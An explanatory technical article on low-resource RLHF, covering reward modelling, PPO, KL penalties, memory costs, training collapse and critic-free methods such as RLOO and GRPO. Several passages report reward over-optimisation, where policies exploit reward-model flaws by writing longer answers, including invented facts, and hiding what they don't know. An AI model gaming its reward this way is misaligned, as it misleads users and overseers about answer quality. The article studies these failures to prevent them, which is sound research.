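# Making RLHF practical with few human labels, little compute and little outside supervision

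## What RLHF needs, and which resources can be scarce

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. After many such judgements, a training procedure makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people preferred. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on models that summarise text. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to all kinds of instructions to train its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was not trained with RLHF.

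RLHF became standard, but it required a hired team of labellers, tens of thousands of rankings and more computing power than most organisations own. Whether a smaller group can get a similar effect with fewer resources depends on what each stage requires.

### The three stages

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pre-training. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A pre-trained model writes fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. In one example that Ouyang and colleagues selected, they asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, and it returned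 three more writing assignments.

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them, token by token. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment, and the written demonstration includes an apology, an explanation and a new deadline.

The next stage is reward modelling. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to a prompt, and a labeller says which is better. In the student's case, the rejected answer is to say you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. One prompt, two answers and a label make a preference pair. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give any answer a numerical score. Labelling takes less effort than the first stage because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, and Zeng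 and colleagues note that demonstrations usually cost more than preference labels.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, now called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token, writes answers, called rollouts, to new prompts. The reward model scores the rollouts, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needs no human labelling. Models that go through all three stages generally do better than models that stop at imitation. Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to exploration, which lets the policy find answers better than any in the demonstrations.

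### From comparisons to scores

Labellers supply an order, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of choice. If two answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the polite letter to the professor scores 2.0 and the rude one 1.0. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 labellers should pick the polite letter. A gap of 3 gives about 95%, and a gap of zero gives even odds. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point, which they did by shifting all scores until the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

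Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit the labellers' choices. The penalty for each preference pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose the polite letter and 1.31 if the labeller chose the rude one. Reducing the total penalty widens the gap between two answers' scores where the labels agree and narrows it where they conflict.

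One can derive the formula by assuming that everyone perceives the same underlying score, plus some random disturbance, and picks whichever answer looks higher at that moment. This treats disagreement between people as noise. But if half the labellers firmly want formal answers and the other half firmly want casual ones, the best-fitting gap in scores is zero, the same as if nobody cared. If the split is nine to one, the gap is about 2.2 in favour of the majority, and a policy trained on that score will follow their preference.

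### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

A reward model is an approximation fitted to limited data, and a policy that pushes hard enough against it will reach answers that score well and read badly. In Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026), *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, the evidence for this comes from experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the reward model's score could go on rising after a more trusted measure of quality had levelled off or fallen. The usual safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The policy π is trained to maximise

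$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \,\right]$$

Here x is a prompt from the set D, y is an answer sampled from the policy, r(x, y) is its score, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The number β sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, so an answer that the policy had made 100 times as probable as before lost about 0.09 points of reward. (Srivastava and Aggarwal print the value as 0.2, which would make the charge 0.92; the original paper has 0.02.)

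This objective has an exact solution, found by multiplying the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer, which no computer can carry out. Reinforcement learning instead approximates the solution by sampling answers, and direct preference optimisation, a later method, avoids the sum.

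### What InstructGPT used

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test. The three training sets looked like this:

| Stage | Training prompts | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | a written answer |
| Reward modelling | 33,207 | a ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | none |

Labellers ranked answers to a further 17,887 prompts for validation. A ranking of four answers yields 6 preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the training rankings produced between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed. That count overstates how much the labellers contributed, because the 36 pairs from one ranking all come from one person at one sitting and are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single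 pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training step prevented this and saved computation.

The labels were also noisy. Two labellers from the training group agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training data and 69.6% of those made by an unseen group. Because people often disagreed with each other, there was not much room for higher accuracy.

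RLHF takes little compute compared with pre-training. For Ouyang and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together under 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) They concluded that the cost of alignment was modest, which was true for OpenAI. But a team that downloads a pre-trained model does no pre-training itself, so these two stages make up nearly all of its compute. A processor sustaining 0.3 petaflop/s would need 200 days for the reinforcement learning alone, and it could not hold the model, whose weights fill 350 GB at two bytes per parameter.

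RLHF can also require pre-training data. Reinforcement learning made OpenAI's models worse at some standard language tests, so OpenAI countered this by mixing in eight examples from GPT-3's pre-training data for every rollout. People who download a model often cannot get the text it was trained on.

### Four different shortages

People use "low-resource" for several conditions that need different solutions. The most familiar is a shortage of human labels. Their cost rises in proportion to their number, and Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) point out in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* that an organisation or community with its own idea of a good answer cannot simply reuse someone else's labels.

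An RLHF project can run short of memory or computing time. Standard PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, a second trained network that predicts future reward. Srivastava and Aggarwal put the memory needed at close to four times that of the policy alone.

A competent judge can be missing even where money and hardware are plentiful. OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, and hiring more ordinary labellers would not supply it. Language models can substitute only if they can tell the better answer from the worse. Galatolo and Beloucif had five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judge pairs from three preference datasets. The smallest scored 50% on all three, which is chance. The largest reached 90% on Nectar and 71% on UltraFeedback, but only 47% on HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's annotators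 agree with each other only about 63% of the time, so noisy labels explain part of that failure. They don't explain all of it, because the same paper's small trained classifier scored between 57% and 62% on that dataset.

Text or preference data from the people the model is meant to serve can also be scarce. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was English, and its labellers were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to a particular group of paid workers, who followed instructions written by OpenAI. Later models may carry the effects of such choices. Galatolo and Beloucif looked at the internal activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes) for answers in PRISM, a dataset that records each annotator's background. The average activations for preferred and rejected answers were clearly separate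 in the pre-trained version of a model, but the separation shrank or disappeared in the version its makers had already aligned. They infer that aligned models make poor judges for people outside the mainstream. The inference is plausible, but it rests on distances between averages in small models, not on a test with the communities themselves.

Easing one of these shortages often worsens another. Galatolo and Beloucif stretch 500 human labels by training a tiny classifier on them and using it to label 50,000 more pairs. This adds about 70% to the training time in their implementation, although they sketch a merged procedure that would avoid most of the increase. An AI judge saves even more human labour, but only where a competent one exists. Srivastava and Aggarwal treat human error as random noise, which averages out as labels accumulate, and a model's error as a consistent bias, which does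 not. Human errors can be consistent too, since 40 contractors working from one company's instructions share biases. But more verdicts from the same model still repeat the same preferences, and if those are mainstream preferences, saving on human labels worsens the shortage of community data.

Saving memory can also take more time. Group relative policy optimisation, a newer algorithm, saves memory by dropping the critic and comparing a group of sampled answers instead, but Srivastava and Aggarwal say that stable training typically takes 64 or more answers per prompt. Pooling labels from several communities gives a team a bigger dataset, but the Bradley-Terry model averages over their preferences, so the largest group determines the score.

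### Two meanings of "sample-inefficient"

The literature often calls PPO "sample-inefficient". Srivastava and Aggarwal use "samples" to mean rollouts: PPO needs fresh answers from the current policy for each round of updates, and generating each one takes computation. Sample inefficiency in this sense doesn't imply that PPO wastes human labels, because rollout efficiency (the improvement per sampled answer) is separate from label efficiency (the improvement per human judgement).

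Reinforcement learning can use many rollouts without needing more human labels. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 256,000 rollouts, about eight per prompt, and no new human labels, because a reward model trained on a fixed set of human rankings can score any number of new answers. An algorithm that needed half as many rollouts would have cut OpenAI's computing bill, but contractors would still have had to rank the same number of answers. A method that queries the reward model less often therefore doesn't help a team that can't afford the rankings.

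### A team with 500 comparisons

A small team that wants to adapt an open model to its own users might have 500 labelled comparisons and one GPU with 80 GB of memory. The team can easily write or collect prompts, and the model can generate as many answers as GPU time allows.

The 500 comparisons have to cover testing as well as training. If the team sets aside 100 for testing and its reward model ranks 70 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 61% to 79%, which is too wide to tell a mediocre reward model from one as good as OpenAI's. That leaves 400 for training, compared with the 33,207 rankings used for InstructGPT. Galatolo and Beloucif's results give a rough idea of how well so few comparisons work. They trained a classifier, much like a reward model, on 500 labelled pairs, using a base model with 0.6 billion parameters. It picked the preferred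 answer 86% of the time on Nectar but only 57% on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. So 500 comparisons can be enough or nearly useless, depending on how clearly the better answers differ from the worse ones.

The processor's memory is just as limited. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so the four models in standard PPO take 56 GB if all are that size. That leaves 24 GB of the processor's 80 GB for everything else that training has to store. With Adam, the optimiser OpenAI used, and full-precision master copies of the weights, the policy alone needs about 98 GB of extra storage.

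## Why PPO is expensive, sample-hungry and unstable

Full training of the policy alone needs more memory than an 80 GB GPU has. PPO also trains a critic, which helps divide the single score for an answer among its hundreds of tokens. Dividing the credit this way accounts for much of the memory and compute PPO needs, and some researchers attribute part of its instability to it too.

### One round of PPO

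At the start of a round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) studied PPO on 7-billion-parameter models and sampled 128 answers at a time. The reward model gives each finished answer a single score, which PPO assigns to the last token. Each token also receives a KL penalty based on how far the policy's probability for it has moved from the reference model's.

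Before each token, the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. If the prediction rises after a token, that token has improved the answer's prospects. The size of the surprise is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $V_t$ is the critic's prediction before token t, $r_t$ is the reward credited to that token, and γ is a discount on later reward. A method called generalised advantage estimation then adds up the surprises from token t onwards, with weights that shrink at a rate λ between 0 and 1:

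$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The sum is the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the token was than what the policy would usually write at that point.

Take the last three tokens of the polite letter to the professor, which scored 2.0. Suppose the critic predicted 0.8, 1.0 and 1.6 before them, and leave out the KL penalty and the discount. The surprises are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and the advantages depend on λ:

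| λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

With λ at 0, the advantages depend almost entirely on the critic, so an inaccurate critic makes them inaccurate. With λ at 1, each advantage is the final score minus one prediction by the critic, which removes most of the critic's influence but adds noise from all the chance events later in the answer. Developers usually choose a value in between.

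PPO then updates both networks. The critic's predictions move towards the reward that actually followed, and the policy changes according to a clipped objective.

### The clipped update

The policy's update maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The parameter ε limits how much change in this ratio PPO rewards, and Srivastava and Aggarwal give 0.1 or 0.2 as typical values.

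Suppose the second token in the table is "apologise", with an advantage of 0.98, and the policy gave it a probability of 10% when writing the letter. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability to 11% makes the ratio 1.1 and the objective 1.08. At 12% the objective reaches 1.18. At 15% the unclipped term is 1.47, but the clipped term is still 1.18, and the formula takes the smaller. Raising the probability above 12% therefore doesn't increase the objective, so the token stops contributing to the gradient.

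If a token has an advantage of −0.98, the objective pushes its probability down, and stops pushing once the probability has fallen from 10% to 8%. If an update for another token has instead raised the probability to 15%, the unclipped term, −1.47, is the smaller of the two, so the objective still pushes the probability back down. The clip therefore removes the incentive to change a probability too much, but doesn't prevent such changes.

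The clip compares the policy only with the version from the start of the current round, so changes can accumulate across rounds. If the probability of "apologise" rose by the full 20% each round, it would go from 10% to 62% in ten rounds. PPO needs the KL penalty as well as the clip because only the penalty compares the policy with the original model.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

Mixed-precision training with Adam takes 16 bytes per trained parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a full-precision copy of the weight and eight for two running averages. A frozen model needs only two bytes per parameter. The calculation below compares PPO with two methods that need fewer models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO has neither a critic nor a reward model.

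| Model, 7 billion parameters each | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, trained | 112 GB | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Critic, trained | 112 GB | none | none |
| Reference model, frozen | 14 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reward model, frozen | 14 GB | 14 GB | none |
| Total | 252 GB | 140 GB | 126 GB |

If the software stores gradients in four bytes, PPO's memory use rises to 40 bytes per policy parameter, or 280 GB, and DPO's to 20 bytes, or 140 GB. With either gradient size, the critic accounts for most of the difference between PPO and DPO. Srivastava and Aggarwal estimate that PPO needs close to four times the policy's memory, but they count every model equally, which is accurate only for the weights. With the optimiser's storage included, the critic takes eight times as much memory as the reward model, so removing the reward model but keeping the critic saves very little memory.

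These totals leave out working memory. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for every token so far, which take about half a megabyte per token in a model the size of LLaMA-7B. Generating 128 answers at once, each 1,000 tokens long including the prompt, would take another 67 GB. The update also needs memory for activations, although software can recompute these instead of storing them. Zheng and colleagues recomputed them on machines with eight 80 GB processors each.

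The table also assumes four separate networks of equal size. Some software attaches the critic to the policy as a small output layer, so the critic needs almost no additional memory. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) chose a separate critic when they modified one such package.

### Why each answer serves for only a few updates

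Answers are slow to generate because the model has to read all its weights from memory for every token. A processor that reads 2 TB of memory a second needs 7 milliseconds to read 14 GB of weights, so an answer of 500 tokens takes at least 3.5 seconds. Generating many answers in parallel spreads this delay across them, but each answer needs memory for its intermediate results, so a team with little memory can generate fewer at once and has to wait longer. The reference model, the reward model and the critic then have to process every finished answer before the model can train on it.

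PPO can make several updates from one set of rollouts. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe it as needing new rollouts for every update step, which is a little too strict. Zheng and colleagues split their 128 answers into batches of 32, so a single pass gave four updates. Further passes quickly become less useful because tokens that have reached the clipping limit no longer contribute to the gradient, and the advantages for the remaining tokens were estimated for an earlier version of the policy.

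The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects only part of this. It adjusts for the change in a token's probability given the preceding words, but not for the change in how likely the policy is to write those preceding words. Small changes also multiply over a long answer. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as probable, even though every token stays well within a 20% clipping limit.

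Two passes are common in practice. Zhu and colleagues made two over each set of 64 answers, and two also worked best in preliminary tests for *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Stale comparisons may do less damage than the theory implies, though. Zheng and colleagues calculated every ratio against the fixed reference model and saw fluctuations only late in training. Adding a KL penalty made training steadier but the final policy worse. The recipe Zheng and colleagues recommend keeps only a small store of recent answers.

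### Two events called collapse

Papers from 2023 use "collapse" for two different failures. In one, PPO works as designed but exploits flaws in the reward model. This happened with Zheng and colleagues' basic version of PPO. The training loss settled and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The answers grew longer, and the policy drifted far from the reference model. The policy also assigned unusually high probability to its own wording, which shows up as low perplexity.

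Lin and colleagues, who mainly studied how RLHF makes models forget earlier skills, describe a more abrupt failure, in which the optimisation itself broke down. Their policy suddenly began to produce refusals or answers that stopped mid-sentence, its answers became shorter and the reward dropped.

A team that tracked only the reward would miss the gradual failure, though it would notice the abrupt one. Zheng and colleagues recommend tracking answer length, perplexity and KL divergence instead, none of which requires human labels.

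### Errors in the critic

The critic's task is harder than the reward model's because it has to score unfinished answers and predict the results of a policy that changes every round. In the letter example, if the critic had predicted 2.5 before the last token instead of 1.6, with λ at 0.95, that token's advantage would fall from 0.40 to −0.50, and PPO would make a good ending less likely. The advantages of the earlier tokens would barely change.

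Lin and colleagues found that in their failed runs, the critic's error rose sharply before the policy collapsed or at the same moment. Raising, lowering or varying the critic's learning rate helped little. They had more success going back to three iterations before a collapse and starting a new critic, which they trained alone for one iteration before continuing. Training still tended to collapse again after 10 to 20 iterations, but the reward got much higher first.

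The timing is consistent with a faulty critic but doesn't prove that the critic was the cause. Any critic's predictions become wrong when the policy abruptly starts writing broken sentences, so the error could be a symptom. The restart doesn't settle the question either, because it replaced both the critic and an already damaged policy. Zheng and colleagues provide some independent support, finding that the early stage was more stable when they trained the critic before the policy began to change. Starting the critic from the reward model rather than the fine-tuned language model made little difference in the end. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the update recipe is the real cause, and others have stopped using a critic altogether.

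### Reward scale and the price of drift

PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, so the penalty's relative strength depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling the spread of the reward model's scores has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β, because the exact solution of the RLHF objective depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β.

Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.3, and a lower coefficient gave a higher final reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. This pattern held over more than 20 runs. Training was unstable with batches of both 128 and 2,048, so they settled on 512. With the final settings, they still ran PPO from three random seeds and kept the best models, which triples the compute and makes PPO look more dependable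 than a single run would be.

Zheng and colleagues also set β to 0.05 and found the penalty essential for long training. They note that Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen no significant effect. A team can't safely copy either value without knowing the spread of the rewards, so it has to search. Testing every combination of even three values each for β, the learning rate and the batch size takes 27 runs.

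Putting rewards on a common scale removes one source of variation. Dividing them by a running standard deviation made no visible difference in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but a stricter treatment did:

$$\tilde{r} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

Reward normalization and clipping subtracts the average reward from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and sets any result beyond a limit δ to that limit. One limit the researchers tried was 0.3. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 76% of them fall beyond it, so most answers count only as above or below average. Even with this limit the policy kept drifting, which the researchers took as a sign that longer training would end in the same collapse. Looser limits brought higher rewards later in training, but the researchers warn that these rewards did not mean better answers.

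### A constant that only PPO notices

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 3 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 5 from every score for another therefore doesn't change how well the reward model fits the labels. But Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that such shifts can change PPO's updates.

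This happens because PPO computes each advantage by subtracting the critic's prediction from the score. Suppose the polite letter scores 2.0, the rude one scores 1.0, and the critic predicts 1.5 for the prompt. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so PPO makes the polite letter more likely and the rude one less likely. If both scores increase by 3 while the critic still predicts 1.5, the advantages become +3.5 and +2.5, and PPO makes both letters more likely, including the one the labellers rejected.

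The error shrinks as the critic learns the new level, but the critic has to learn a separate level for every kind of prompt, and those levels contain no information about what people prefer. Setting one average for all prompts, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, doesn't remove the differences between prompts, and neither does subtracting the average reward of a batch.

### Repairs from 2023

Wu and colleagues' remedy, pairwise PPO (P3O), has the policy write two answers to each prompt and bases the update on the difference between their rewards, so any constant added to both cancels. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons and to the supervised model's in 69.3%. The modest lead over PPO doesn't show how much of PPO's trouble comes from shifted rewards, because P3O also removes the critic, along with its errors, and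 updates on whole answers instead of single tokens. Any of these changes could account for the gain.

Zhu and colleagues kept the critic and replaced the clipped ratio. Their method, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), minimises a squared error:

$$\left(\log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \log \pi_{\text{init}}(a|s) - \frac{\hat{A}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)^2$$

Here a is the next token, s is the text before it, and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. This λ, unrelated to the one in the advantage sum, controls how far the policy may drift. A token with an advantage of zero should keep its original probability, and one with a positive advantage should have its original probability multiplied by $e^{\hat{A}/\lambda}$. The target is defined relative to $\pi_{\text{init}}$, so drift cannot build up from round to round as it can with the clip.

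PPO's reward began to fall after some steps on models of 125 million and 1 billion parameters, while APA stayed stable. PPO was steadier on larger models. APA also reached higher rewards from the same number of rollouts, but it depends on fresh answers, and its performance dropped considerably when trained on a fixed dataset.

Zhu and colleagues blame PPO's instability on its KL controller, which adjusts the KL penalty during training. Without the penalty, their PPO was about as sample-efficient as APA, but it drifted further from the initial model for the reward it gained. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, whose models collapsed when the penalty was too low, but differences between the experiments could explain it. On the dialogue dataset, Zhu and colleagues trained only the last two layers of each model, which limits the damage an update can do, and they measured efficiency by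 the reward model's score.

APA keeps PPO's critic but removes the clip, P3O keeps the clip but removes the critic, and both improved on PPO. These results make it hard to attribute PPO's problems to either component alone. Both papers also compared against PPO with mostly standard settings, and a more carefully tuned PPO might have done better.

Zheng and colleagues built such a version, called PPO-max. It normalises and clips rewards, applies a KL penalty at every token, trains the critic in advance and limits the size of updates to both networks. It also mixes in pre-training data, as OpenAI did. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. Annotators preferred the resulting English model to its supervised starting point on 62% of harmlessness prompts, and preferred the starting point on 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. The comparison shows that PPO can work at this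 size, but not that it beats a method that needs less compute.

PPO-max still required supervised fine-tuning. When Zheng and colleagues applied PPO directly to a pre-trained model, the model's command of language deteriorated badly. With this recipe, a team cannot avoid paying for written demonstrations by going straight to reinforcement learning.

### Over-optimisation when labels are scarce

A stable run can still make answers worse, because PPO raises the reward model's score in any way it can. Zheng and colleagues looked at the test pairs where their reward models' scores conflicted most with human preferences. The Chinese model gave higher scores to longer answers, some of which contained invented facts. The English model gave lower scores to answers that admitted to lacking information. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, the model scored a reply that called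 it a kind of porridge above one that asked for more details. Training against those scores teaches a policy to write longer answers and to hide what it doesn't know.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the problem systematically, using a "gold standard" reward model instead of people to label the data for training other reward models. This made it possible to check the gold score throughout training, which would be far too expensive with human judges. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the gold score is approximately a simple function of the square root of the KL divergence. On this square-root scale, a policy with a divergence of 16 has drifted twice as far as one with a divergence of 4. The practical lesson is to compare algorithms by the reward they reach at a given drift. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a version of DPO that had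 drifted considerably further than P3O won 49.5% of its comparisons with P3O by the reward model's score, but only 45.4% by GPT-4's judgement.

The gold standard was a model, so the experiment leaves out the disagreements and mistakes of real labellers, which matter most when there are few labels.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose answers differ in true quality, the reward model adds an independent error to each one, and both follow normal distributions. If the reward model puts a random pair in the right order with probability p, and one picks answers for their high scores, the share of the gain that is real is

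$$\sin^2\left(\pi\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

Galatolo and Beloucif's 500-label classifier reached 86% accuracy on Nectar, and at that accuracy about 82% of the gain in score is real. It reached 57% on HH-RLHF, where the real share is about 5% and the rest is error. Noisy test labels make the classifier look less accurate than it is, so the true share on HH-RLHF is probably higher. However, the calculation also assumes that errors stay the same size, which biases the estimates upward. As the policy changes during training, it writes answers unlike any that labellers compared, and this happens sooner when there are fewer comparisons.

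Accuracy on held-out pairs may not reveal the weakness. Zheng and colleagues' reward models reached nearly their full accuracy after about a fifth of a pass through the training pairs, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with a reward model taken from that point. Stopping early cut both training time and data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer comparisons. But it does show that reward models with similar test scores can differ in how well they work when PPO optimises against them.

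Checking directly whether the trained policy is better than the one it started from means asking people, which also takes labels. A team needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. A team with only 500 comparisons in total would have to stop training early, using mostly drift and answer length to decide when.

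## Online training without a critic and with small adapters

Training all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO takes 252 GB of memory, including 112 GB for the critic, the network that estimates the expected reward. The software can get a rougher estimate without a critic by sampling several answers to the same prompt from the policy and averaging their scores.

### The group average as a baseline

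Training without a critic goes back to REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. If every reward is positive, REINFORCE raises the log-probability of every answer it samples, including the bad ones, and the policy improves only because good answers are raised more. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the expected reward, makes the algorithm lower the log-probability of below-average answers instead. This reduces noise in the updates without changing their average direction, provided the baseline for an answer doesn't depend on that answer.

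Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought a version called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to RLHF. The policy writes k answers, and the baseline for each one is the average reward of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

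$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

A later variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four letters to the professor and they score 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The other three letters average 0.33, so the first letter's RLOO advantage is 0.67. GRPO uses the average of all four scores, 0.5, and their standard deviation, 0.33.

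| Reward | RLOO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.90 | −0.30 |

Adding 3 to every score changes nothing in any of the three columns, so arbitrary shifts in scores between prompts don't matter. RLOO's advantages are always k/(k−1) times Dr. GRPO's, so a small change in the learning rate makes the two equivalent.

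GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more, because each prompt has its own. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. With a learned reward model, a gap of 0.01 is probably noise, but GRPO gives it the same weight as a gap of 1. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, saw a related problem when they normalised PPO's advantages over each batch. Once the reward stopped growing, the updates stayed as large as before but became chaotic, and the model slowly got worse.

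The original GRPO also averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so each token in a long bad answer gets a smaller penalty. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as a correction for this kind of bias and for the artificial growth in answer length that came with it.

### What the group costs

The policy has to generate at least two answers per prompt, and generation is slow. Ahmadian and colleagues used two or four answers, so the 64 or more that Srivastava and Aggarwal give for stable GRPO training is not a minimum. ReMax, a method from the same period, samples one answer, generates a second by always taking the most probable token, and uses the second answer's reward as the baseline.

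When all the answers in a group get the same score, the group provides no training signal and the compute spent generating it is wasted. This happens often when the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 43% chance of containing no correct one. At a success rate of 50%, the chance that all eight are right or all eight are wrong is under 1%. Some teams therefore pick prompts of intermediate difficulty. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this practice, along with methods that train only on the most informative rollouts. Scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, but near-ties carry little information.

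Every token in an answer also gets the same advantage. If a letter has a good apology and a rude closing line, the update makes both more likely or both less likely, and the model can learn to tell them apart only by training on many other letters. *PS-PPO* (2026) notes that this also increases computation, because spreading one signal over all the tokens requires backpropagating through the entire answer.

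### RLOO against PPO in 2024

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO guards against large, noisy updates, which are a problem for policies that start from random weights but mostly not for RLHF. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less erratic. In their PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly helped. The reward also rose steadily as they moved λ towards 1, where the advantages rely least on the critic.

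They then compared methods on a summarisation dataset (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), using Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against reference answers from the datasets. "Vanilla policy gradient" here means PPO without clipping and with λ set to 1. It still trains a second network to predict a baseline.

| Win rate, % | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
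|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO beat PPO in every comparison, but dropping the learned baseline accounts for little of the gain, since the two methods between them differ by at most three points. Much of the 32-point gap on the Llama model comes from removing clipping and the reliance on the critic's intermediate predictions, and most of the rest comes from sampling several answers.

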